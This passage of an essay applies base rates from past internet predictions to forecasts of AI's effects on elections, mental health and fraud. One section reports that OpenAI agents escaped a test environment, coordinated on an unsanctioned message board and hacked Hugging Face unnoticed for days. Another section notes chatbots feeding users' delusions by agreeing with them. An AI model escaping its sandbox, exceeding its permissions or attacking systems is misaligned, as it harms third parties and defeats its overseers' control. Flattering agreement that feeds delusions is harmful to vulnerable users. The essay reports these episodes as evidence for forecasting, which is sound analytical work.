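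How much the choice of class matters depends on what the estimate is for, and it often matters less than people expect. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $4 million loss if the warning is right. It is worth taking if the warning has more than a 25% chance of coming true, and every class in the table except the panics and the futurists has a base rate above that. If the precaution costs $2 million, the threshold is 50%, and the remaining classes fall on both sides of it. Spending much time arguing about which class fits best makes sense only in the second case.

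A forecaster who needs a single number can start with the success rate of a broad class of predictions and update it with the results of a narrower one. For example, the 35% success rate for long-range forecasts can be given the weight of ten predictions, or 3.5 hits and 6.5 misses. Adding the two hits and one miss of the pessimistic 2004 statements gives 5.5 ÷ 13, or 0.42. Adding the three misses of the optimistic ones gives 3.5 ÷ 13, or 0.27. The estimate for the pessimistic statements is still higher, but by 15 percentage points instead of the 40 that the uniform prior gave.

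Deciding how many predictions the broad class should be worth takes judgment, and the choice can change the answer. The estimates are 0.54 and 0.14 if it is worth two predictions, and 0.37 and 0.33 if it is worth 50. The more someone thinks predicting the internet's effects was like predicting population or energy use, the larger the number they should choose.

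## Which parts of the internet record apply to AI

A base rate from past internet predictions is a sensible starting point for an AI forecast only if predictions about the two technologies succeed or fail for similar reasons. Asking whether AI is "like" the internet doesn't settle whether they do, because people have compared AI with many things, and choosing one comparison already assumes part of the forecast. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 analogies and describes cases in which the choice of analogy influenced internet policy.

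### What AI shares with the internet

Generative AI has spread about as fast as the internet did, measured from each technology's first usable product. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates that product to 1995 for the commercial internet and 2019 for generative AI, when OpenAI released GPT-2. In years five and six, 39–45% of adults were using generative AI. About the same share of households had internet access in year five, while personal computers took 22 years to reach that share and electricity took 26. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would put AI well ahead of the internet.

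Writers who expect AI to repeat social media's history usually stress a different similarity, how the companies make money. In *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, blame social media's harms on five traits: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. They argue that AI has all five, and predict that companies will come under pressure to put advertisements into chatbot conversations.

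That forecast has held up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a last resort in 2024 (Olson, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*), but by January 2026 the company was turning to them and Google was preparing ads for its own chatbot. Someone who had studied only television might have predicted the same thing, but reasoning from social media to AI worked in this case.

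Some of the people warning about AI also warned about social media. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) names Roger McNamee, Frances Haugen, Yuval Noah Harari and Tristan Harris, all critics of social media who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares generative AI and social media on 21 features. They match on 12, including personalization, recording what users do and hiding how their algorithms make decisions. They differ on the other nine. For example, people talk with a chatbot itself, while a social network connects them to each other. Appel considers most of the differences matters of degree for the purposes of regulation.

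The differences between social media and AI can matter more for forecasting. Warnings that people would sort themselves into like-minded groups, or that a teenager would suffer because her friends were online, depended on users being connected to each other, so they don't carry over to a chatbot that one person uses alone. Appel also noted that AI companies mostly relied on subscriptions, though that difference has shrunk since ChatGPT began carrying ads.

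### One history, opposite lessons

Many writers cite social media to argue that society must not make the same mistake with AI. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recalls co-founding Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, when platforms let outside researchers see internal data but could withdraw access at any time. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, describe Meta's $18 billion child-safety settlement with American states, reached years after the risks had become apparent. In a letter to AI companies, published by the South Carolina Attorney General in 2025, 44 attorneys general admitted that government watchdogs had been too slow with social media and said they had learned from it.

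These writers' policy advice can be good even if the harm is uncertain, but some of them treat it as settled that social media caused the damage. The causal verdicts on polarization and teenage depression in the earlier sections were 0.4 and 0.45, so anyone who applies this record to AI has to account for the same doubt.

Others have drawn the opposite advice from the same history. Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues (2019) argued in *Better Future through AI* that Facebook and YouTube would probably not have produced so much creativity if governments had regulated them like traditional media from the start. They recommended leaving consumer AI alone until regulation became absolutely necessary. Both groups accept the analogy but disagree about whether the benefits of social media outweighed its harms.

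### What AI does that the internet did not

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board.

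Almost every internet prediction scored earlier is about something a person does, such as a swindler writing to a victim or a police officer requesting phone records. The nearest precedent for AI agents is the computer worm, which spreads without anyone steering it. But the Conficker worm followed instructions its creators had written, while the agents at OpenAI worked out their own way in.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) responds to people who dismissed the episode. Some called it a marketing stunt. Platformer points out that OpenAI lost control of its models, which hacked one of its partners, and that the company did not notice for several days. A company would be unlikely to do this for publicity. Others said there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions, but a company whose servers are under attack has much the same problem whether or not the intruder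 is sentient.

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a company's own test, which is a problem for the best-known argument that the past is a good guide to AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think society should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, which gives everyone time to respond. Most of the internet's harms did arise that way.

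They could answer that OpenAI had given the models tools and left them unattended, so the remedy is ordinary security. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports part of that answer. It describes the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology as "difficult to sustain," since automated planning and self-copying software both have long histories. It also points out that a model's autonomy depends on the permissions and resources people give it.

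AI capabilities also change faster than the internet did. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework, which defines a "critical" model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Fifteen months later, according to Platformer, safety experts said the models in the break-in had reached that level.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI reaches people differently from the internet. In the 1990s, high prices, slow connections and a shortage of websites slowed adoption while people learned to use the internet, whereas a new AI capability reaches everyone with an account at once. But they argue that access does not by itself change how people work. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

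Some forecast harms, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, have no counterpart among the internet predictions scored here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes society's defences against AI's risks, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, as uneven and largely untested. The attorneys general think the potential harms of AI "dwarf the impact of social media." If they are right, the internet record may still help to estimate how often warnings come true, but it can't show how bad the results would be.

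### The argument that this is another panic

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics and says the earlier ones all proved wrong. One of its examples is a 1964 New Republic article that said the world had entered an age of famine. The Daily Beast argues that people who exaggerated the dangers of social media are now exaggerating those of AI. It objects to the often-repeated claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, because only 3% of the 4,271 experts contacted for the survey behind it answered that question.

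The objection to the survey is fair, but a bad statistic about a risk doesn't show that the risk is small. The list of panics has the selection problem described in the previous section. Predictions of human extinction have another problem. Nobody would be left to record a correct one, so their success rate has to be zero in any record that someone can read.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) handles this better than most. It describes the number of failed apocalypses as suspicious and discusses why people are so ready to believe in them, but acknowledges that readers should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

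### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The famine forecasts are harder to score. If people act on a warning and the harm never arrives, the warning scores 0, the same as a groundless one. In the 1960s farmers in India and Pakistan began planting high-yielding wheat, and their harvests rose quickly. But plant breeders had been developing those varieties in Mexico since the 1940s, so the warnings of the 1960s could at most have led governments to adopt them faster.

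Anyone who wrongly predicted harm can claim that their warning prevented it, so a scorer should ask for evidence that people acted before the harm was due and because of the warning. Ideally, the harm also occurred in places where nobody acted.

**Spam filtering** passes only part of this test. Experts at the FTC's 1995 hearings expected spam to get worse, and it did. Filters then kept most of it out of people's inboxes, and their effect is unusually clear because similar messages were sent to people with and without good filters. But e-mail providers were responding to spam that was already arriving. The warning had come true before people contained the harm, so there is no failed forecast to excuse.

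**Card security** is similar, and the size of the response is easier to estimate. In the CyberSource surveys, fraud fell from 3.6% of online revenue in 2000 to 0.9% in 2012. The 2012 losses of $3.5 billion imply sales of about $390 billion, so at the old rate merchants would have lost about $14 billion. Better security may have prevented up to $10.5 billion of fraud that year. The amount was probably lower, because sales would have grown more slowly if fraud had stayed at 3.6%. Merchants and banks had a strong motive to act because they bore most of the losses. In Britain, chip-and-PIN cards reduced fraud with lost and stolen cards in the mid-2000s, but fraud using card details online and by phone increased.

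It is unclear whether defences like these would work against AI. In an essay quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best protection against AI-written phishing is to scan and filter e-mail rather than restrict what people can write. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that such controls would be useful early on but expects them to fail against systems much more capable than people, partly because ordinary security isn't designed for a spam filter that might plot against its users.

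Of the scored warnings, the 2004 prediction of a devastating attack is the most likely to have prevented the event it predicted. American regulators approved mandatory security standards for the electricity grid in 2008, well before the prediction's 2014 deadline. If a scorer therefore treats the prediction as void, the pessimistic 2004 statements have two hits out of two instead of two out of three, and their base rate rises from 0.60 to 0.75. But there is no known case of the standards stopping an attempted attack that large, so the prediction should still score 0, with 0.75 reported as the alternative base rate.

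Timing alone can sometimes rule out the excuse that a rule prevented the predicted harm. *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector* (Masnick, 2026) argues that the European Union's rule on labelling AI content is aimed at a threat that "never really materialized." A defender might say the rule is why, but Narayanan and Kapoor had written in September 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not appeared, and in August 2026 Anthropic was still explaining how it would comply with the rule. Earlier measures, such as the platforms' own policies, might have helped.

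Responses to a technology can make hopeful predictions fail too, as China's internet controls did. In the conversation among Karpf and colleagues, Sarah Jackson says optimists and pessimists both tend to be wrong because they overlook how people behave and how politics and economics shape a technology.

The internet base rates measure how often warnings came true when people were free to respond to them. That is the right number for forecasting what will happen, but someone deciding whether to act needs the chance of harm *if nobody acts*, which is higher. If six of ten warnings came true and action prevented a seventh, the first number is 60% and the second is 70%.

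### Harms that nobody asked about

A record from one period can also mislead forecasters in the next, because its questions reflect how people saw the technology at the time. The 2004 canvassing left out fraud, and Cascio admitted that futurists had missed emotion. Forecasters have since learned to ask about mental health, polarization and misinformation, but people associate those harms with social media, and AI's worst effects may be different.

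There are early signs of this. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI companions, and the delusions some users develop when a chatbot keeps agreeing with them, took most observers by surprise. They concede that people expected some kind of addiction or mental health problem by analogy with social media, but not these in particular. They also describe a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, about what 2026 would look like. Its predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate," but those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later acknowledged.

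A base rate doesn't show which harms forecasters were never asked about. A scorer can measure this gap by listing the main harms at the end of a period and counting how many the forecasters had been asked about. For the 2004 canvassing, the list would include political hostility, which was on the questionnaire, and online fraud and teenage depression, which were not. Kristin Bride, who campaigned for safer social media after her son's death, raised the same worry about AI with Huamani and Ortutay: "How are we going to get at what we don't know is coming?"

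### A checklist for borrowing the base rate

Five tests can show whether an AI forecast resembles the internet predictions closely enough. The table applies them to two forecasts.

DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit* (2026) reprints a New York Times essay by Zoë Hitzig, who resigned as a researcher at OpenAI the week it began testing ads. OpenAI promised to label the ads, put them at the bottom of answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT says. Hitzig expects the first ads to follow these rules but worries that later ones won't. She points out that Facebook once let users vote on policy changes and then dropped the votes.

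The other forecast is from the AI Futures Project, which predicted in 2025 that AI will begin improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will overcome most of the limits people now point to.

| Test | Hitzig: OpenAI will weaken its advertising rules | AI Futures Project: AI will improve itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Same mechanism:** does it come about in the same way? | Yes. Advertising rewards a company for holding people's attention | No. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems |
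| **Same actor:** is the same kind of person or organisation doing it? | Yes. A company with a free service and hundreds of millions of users | Partly. Companies start the process, but AI does more and more of the work |
| **Same measure:** would similar evidence settle it? | Yes. Published rules and regulators' findings | No. Nothing in the internet record measures it |
| **Similar horizon:** is the deadline about as far away? | Yes. Facebook introduced user votes in 2009 and ended them in 2012 | Partly. The period is similar, but much more could change within it |
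| **Similar room for a response:** could people step in as easily? | Mostly. Regulators can punish broken promises, and users can leave without losing their friends | Probably not. It would happen quickly and inside the companies |

Hitzig's forecast passes. A scorer could ask whether, by February 2030, OpenAI has withdrawn one of the three promises or a regulator or court has found that it broke one. The rate at which pessimistic predictions about the internet came true is a fair starting point for estimating how likely that is. Facebook's history is not a fair starting point, because Hitzig chose that example after the company's promises had eroded. A random sample of promises by internet companies would make a better reference class than either.

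American law has largely shielded social media companies from liability, according to Sanders and Schneier's *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025), whereas courts are still deciding when a company is liable for what its AI does. One ruling required Air Canada to honor what its AI customer service agent had promised. More liability could make companies careful sooner than Facebook was, or it could lead them to make vaguer promises.

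Many forecasts will pass some tests and fail others, so it helps to set a rule beforehand. A reasonable one is to drop the internet record if the mechanism or the measure differs, and otherwise to halve its weight for each other test the forecast fails. The previous section gave long-range forecasts of all kinds a 35% success rate with the weight of ten predictions, and counted the pessimists' wider internet record as about three hits in four predictions. Combining them gives an estimate of 0.46 for a forecast that passes every test. With one failed test, the internet record counts as 1.5 hits in two and the estimate falls to 0.42. With two failed tests, it falls to 0.39. Halving is a convention, and a forecaster who thinks a difference matters more can cut the weight further.

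The self-improvement forecast differs from the internet predictions in both mechanism and measure, so the internet rate is no guide to it. That doesn't make the forecast unlikely. The AI Futures Project compares the situation to early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Base-raters" noted that very bad scenarios seldom happen, while "growthers" looked at how fast cases were multiplying and turned out to be right. The group admits that it chose a favourable example, and that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

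When the checklist rules out the internet record, a forecaster has to study the process itself, as the growthers did. For self-improvement, that means measuring how much of AI research AI systems already do and whether this speeds up progress. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they accept that if self-improvement happens, their whole view is more likely to be wrong.

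## Adjusting present forecasts of AI's effects

A forecast needs a date and a measure before anyone can apply a base rate to it, and many current forecasts about AI and society lack one or both. Surveys of experts are the best source of forecasts that have them. Some survey organisers now ask questions that can be scored later, while others repeat the wording faults of 2004 to 2012.

### What the expert surveys ask

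The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most careful survey. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of 339 experts who answer questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

The panel's best questions can be scored with a figure that someone else publishes regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index will class as authoritarian. There are two now, China and Russia. If AI progress is rapid by 2030, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that there will be at least four by 2040. If progress is slower, the forecast can't be scored, like the 2004 claim that filtering would polarize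 politics.

The panel's forecast of global life satisfaction is just as easy to check. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, median forecasts for 2040 mostly stay around 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI advances. Most of the panel are therefore sceptical that AI will raise life satisfaction much, although they expect large gains in health and wealth.

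Other questions from the same panel are much vaguer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 68.4% of experts, 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. The question doesn't specify a measure, and each percentage is the share of the group that agreed, not a probability.

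The Forecasting Research Institute once confused a share with a probability. It asked panelists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid was 23%, which the institute at first presented as the experts' probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid. Readers discussed the error in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report. AIGazine, a news site, reports the figure as 23% odds of rapid progress.

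In a report published in April 2025, Pew Research Center found that 56% of the 1,013 AI experts and 17% of the 5,410 American adults it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question a year later, 57.5% of its experts and 42.0% of the public gave a positive answer. The 25-point gap between the two results for the public may reflect a shift in opinion, but it could also come from differences in the samples or answer choices. Neither question defines a positive effect.

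In 2024, a new center at Elon University, Imagining the Digital Future, took over the work of the center that ran the old canvassings, according to the university's *About the Imagining the Internet Center*. A year later it asked about 300 experts how AI would change twelve human traits by 2035. More of them expected harm than benefit for nine of the twelve, including empathy and mental well-being. Unlike many of the 1990s predictions, the question sets a date, but it doesn't specify how to measure empathy.

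Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses reported* (2022) is a good example of a forecasting question. It asked whether losses reported to the FBI's complaint center for 2022 would reach $9.0 billion, and named the FBI's next annual report as the source. The total was $10.3 billion, so the answer was yes. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is also a good example because it records whether each question has since been resolved or annulled, alongside forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems.

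| Forecast | What would settle it | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| FBI-reported losses in 2026, 2028 and 2031 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The FBI's annual report | None |
| Authoritarian states among the ten largest economies in 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The democracy index | Void unless AI progress is rapid |
| World life satisfaction in 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The Gallup World Poll | None |
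| Share of the panel that will call progress rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | A later survey of the panel | Easy to mistake for a probability |
| AI's effect on relationships over 20 years (Forecasting Research Institute) | Nothing named | No measure, and an agreement share |
| AI's effect on the country over 20 years (Pew) | Nothing named | No measure, and an agreement share |
| AI's effect on twelve human traits by 2035 (Elon) | Nothing named | Traits without an agreed measure |

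### Elections: a warning that has come due

For its *Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024, the World Economic Forum asked about 1,500 experts to rate how severe 34 risks would be over the next two years. Misinformation and disinformation ranked first, extreme weather second and armed conflict between states fifth. The report linked the top risk to AI and to the many elections due in that period, and warned that false information might undermine the legitimacy of new governments.

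The forecast's two-year period ended in January 2026. Its ranking is hard to defend if severity means deaths or money, because the war in Ukraine killed tens of thousands of people in each of those years. But the experts rated severity without any unit, so they could have meant something else. They also rated all false information, including what people write without AI.

A scorer can test a narrower version of the warning about elections by checking whether, between January 2024 and January 2026, a court or election authority annulled or reran a national election because of AI-generated content, or a credible study found that such content changed who won.

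Romania comes closest to a hit. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, and the ruling mentioned the opaque use of artificial intelligence as well as undeclared funding. The intelligence files the government released were mainly about coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, which don't require AI, but a lenient scorer could still count Romania as a hit.

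Researchers who looked for AI-made fakes in other elections found few. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 that went viral during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and found no evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the American result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Meta had a motive to play the problem down, and none of these counts includes fakes that nobody recognised. The verdict on the election warning is 0.1 because of Romania.

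#### The 2026 midterms

Warnings about AI's effect on elections returned before the 2026 American midterms, usually with the word "could." The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election," then repeated the warning for 2026. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* about tests in which several chatbots produced realistic photos of ballot fraud. A scorer has to code both headlines as "cannot be scored," for the same reason as Sunstein's warning about echo chambers.

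AI-made campaign material did grow enormously. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found 33 AI-made political ads by May and 164 by 4 September, with nearly $80 million behind them. By October the project had found 220 ads and $137 million in spending, up from $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the final spending total and reports that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

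These totals are too low, because the project finds ads through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI. The 2024 figure may be further off, since fewer people were looking for AI ads then. But $187 million is less than 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact projected for all political advertising in the cycle.

AI-generated political ads don't seem to have swayed voters. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes "bruising" Republican losses. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won a Senate seat in Texas as a Democrat. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. But a party's ads can help even when it loses badly, since it might have lost by more without them. Only an experiment in which some places get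 the ads and others don't would measure their effect.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew finding that 8% of American adults used a chatbot for information about the election. It also describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University in which AI systems correctly answered about 92–95% of questions about when, where and how to vote, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If each of those roughly 21 million adults had asked one such question, between 1.1 and 1.7 million would have received a wrong answer. That is a small share of the electorate, but it is more than the number of people who vote in many Senate races.

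*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center for Justice in which popular chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections. Most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-made pictures, audio or video, even when they had created it.

#### The 2028 election

Warnings about AI-made content in elections will return in 2028, so it is worth deciding now how to score them. The test could be whether a court or election authority voids the presidential result in any state because of such content, or whether a credible study published by the end of 2029 finds that it changed who won.

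The previous section's estimate of 0.46 for warnings that resemble the internet ones would be far too high here, because most of those warnings were about something increasing, such as scams or surveillance, while this question is about a rare event in one election. National elections are a better reference class, and about 70 countries held one in 2024. If Romania doesn't count as a hit, there were none, and the rule of succession gives (0 + 1) ÷ (70 + 2) = 1.4%, with an interval from almost zero to 5%. If Romania counts, it gives 2.8%, with an interval from 0.3% to 8%.

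The strongest evidence for raising the estimate is about persuasion. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The one arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of ads tested in earlier elections. Few people have such conversations yet. If the 8% of adults who consulted chatbots in 2026 had all talked with one arguing for the same side, the average shift among all adults would have been about 0.3 points (0.08 × 3.9). That could still matter in a state decided by a few thousand votes, and more people will be using chatbots by 2028.

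Doubling the higher starting rate to allow for this gives 5.6%. The lower rate stays at 1.4%, so the range is about 1% to 6%.

A vaguer warning is much more likely to come true. Experts told CNA that the real harm of AI in the midterms may have been deeper divisions and less trust. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School argues that Americans are losing faith in institutions to tell them what is true and that AI makes this worse. Pew asks voters after each presidential election whether it was run well, so forecasters could predict whether fewer will say so in 2028 than in 2024.

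This forecast resembles the internet warnings, so 0.46 is a fair starting probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the starting odds are 0.46 ÷ 0.54, or 0.85. Evidence that is twice as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong doubles the odds.

The share who said the election was run well rose from 59% in 2020 to 88% in 2024 because Republicans, who had distrusted the 2020 count, won. This is the most useful evidence for the forecast, though it is unrelated to AI, because a share that high has more room to fall than to rise. If this evidence multiplies the odds of a fall by between two and four, the odds become 1.7 to 3.4, or a probability of **0.6 to 0.8**. A fall would not show that AI caused it.

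### Mental health: chatbots and companions

The panel's warning that AI will make people worse at forming relationships can't be scored as written, and its 20-year horizon is too long to help much with decisions now. A scorer could instead use the government's time-use survey to check whether Americans spend less time with friends in person in 2030 than in 2025. This leaves out the quality of friendships, but the same measure settled Norman Nie's 2000 warning about the internet.

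The forecast only partly passes the checklist. If chatbots replace evenings people would have spent with friends, the mechanism is the one Nie described. But nothing in the internet record matches a chatbot feeding someone's delusions by agreeing with them, so the internet base rate doesn't apply to that harm.

For the first kind of harm, the nearest reference class is the five pessimistic predictions about mental health and relationships that received outcome verdicts. They averaged 0.54, which is about 2.7 hits in five. On their own they give a base rate of 0.53, with a wide interval from 0.19 to 0.85. Adding the long-range forecasts of all kinds, with the weight of ten predictions, gives:

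(3.5 + 2.7) ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.41

The interval around this estimate is 0.19 to 0.67.

#### What the trials found

Trials of chatbots have produced both good and worrying results. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Some used Therabot, a chatbot the team had trained for therapy, for four weeks, while the others were put on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by about half in the chatbot group, which did better than the waiting list by about 0.85 standard deviations. That is more than three times the benefit that May and colleagues found from cutting back on social media. But people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, which tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is. Clinical staff also watched the conversations for signs of danger,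 a protection that few users of commercial companion chatbots have.

A trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, also from 2025, is closer to ordinary use. They assigned 981 people to talk with ChatGPT daily for four weeks, by text or in one of two voices, on different kinds of topics. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomized the type of conversation but let participants choose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked longer. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so it can't show what would have happened without one.

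Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether people who use a companion for years lose friends. Both randomized individuals, so they would also miss effects that spread among friends.

These results hardly change the estimate, and the trend matters more. Time with friends had been falling for years before modern chatbots existed, and it could keep falling for the same reasons. But people may still be returning to habits the pandemic interrupted. Multiplying the odds by between one and two gives a probability of **0.4 to 0.6** that people will spend less time with friends in 2030.

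#### How large could a national effect be?

Some people expect AI companions to cause a mental health crisis on the scale of the one they attribute to social media. The number of users limits how soon that could happen. Experts on the panel expected 15% of adults to use AI companions by 2030 and 30% by 2040, according to AIGazine.

Suppose companions were as harmful as the Australian study's estimate for more than two hours of social media a day, which multiplied the risk of high depressive symptoms by 1.29. With 15% of adults using them, the national rate would rise by about 4%:

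1 + 0.29 × 0.15 = 1.04

If 10 adults in 100 had such symptoms before, 10.4 would have them afterwards, a change an ordinary survey could easily miss. At 30%, the rise would be about 9%.

Use is more common among teenagers. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents, found in 2025 that 52% of those aged 13 to 17 used AI companions at least a few times a month. The same calculation gives a rise of 15%, but most of these teenagers use companions far less than two hours a day, so the true figure would be smaller even if the risk were the same. A national increase large enough for a forecaster to identify by 2030 is therefore unlikely, with a reasonable probability range of 5–15%. This calculation assumes that chatbots do no more harm per user than social media, which nobody has established.

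#### Harms without a precedent

Several families have sued OpenAI and the companion-app company Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. These cases can show that a particular chatbot behaved dangerously but not how common such harm is.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year. If each of them did so in just one week, about 0.1% would be doing so in any week (5 ÷ 52). OpenAI's figure is therefore roughly what we might see if people already considering suicide were talking to a chatbot about it.

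To learn whether chatbots make things worse, researchers need to compare similar people with and without access, or the same chatbot before and after a change in how it responds. Companies could make the second comparison now. Forecasters should wait for such a comparison before putting a number on this kind of harm, because they can't estimate it from the internet's base rates.

### Fraud: the $40 billion forecast

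Deloitte made the most quoted forecast about AI and fraud in 2024. Its Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI "could" help raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. It described this as 32% annual growth, although four years at that rate would reach only about $37 billion. Deloitte's article later gives the figure as "as much as" $40 billion, which suggests it is the top of a range.

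Deloitte's $40 billion is best read as a forecast of all reported fraud losses in a world with generative AI, though people often repeat it as the amount that AI-enabled fraud will cost. Its starting point of $12.3 billion in 2023 is almost the same as the $12.5 billion in losses of every kind that the FBI recorded that year, when hardly anyone was losing money to generative AI. Deloitte's forecasters gave each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud a risk score, then chose growth rates for different levels of AI adoption.

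A scorer can then check whether the FBI's report for 2027, due in spring 2028, records at least $40 billion in losses. On the popular reading, the scorer would count only losses in complaints that mention AI. The word "could" would normally make the forecast impossible to score, but Deloitte calls it a prediction and gives a number and a date, so a scorer can reasonably test the number and note the hedge in the verdict.

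#### The first count of AI complaints

The FBI's report for 2025, the first to count complaints mentioning AI, provides a starting figure for the second question. There were 22,364 such complaints, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses mentioning AI | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
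| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

The average complaint mentioning AI involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is mostly because 71% of the AI losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI.

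The count is almost certainly too low. Victims have to notice that a scammer used AI and then mention it, and the FBI concludes from the investment figures that many do not realise how far AI was involved. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor, and reports that when the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud last year, 78% did not yet know they were being scammed. Those victims are unlikely to know whether a person or an AI wrote the messages. Accountants who pay a false invoice are even less likely to know whether a chatbot wrote the e-mail, which may be why AI appears in only 1% of losses from business email compromise. Many victims also never report the crime. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) quotes agency staff who say victims lack an incentive to report when it is unclear who could help.

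The count could also include losses that AI did not cause. Some investment scams sell a fictitious AI trading program, so a victim who describes one mentions AI even if the scammer never used it. Other scams used AI but would have worked without it. There is no count from an earlier year for comparison, and the number will probably rise next year as more victims learn to look for AI.

Recorded losses in cases that mention AI would have to grow 45-fold in two years to reach $40 billion. Even if true losses were already ten times the recorded amount, they would have to more than quadruple, and victims would have to recognise AI nearly every time. The chance of this is below 1%.

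#### The chance of $40 billion in total losses

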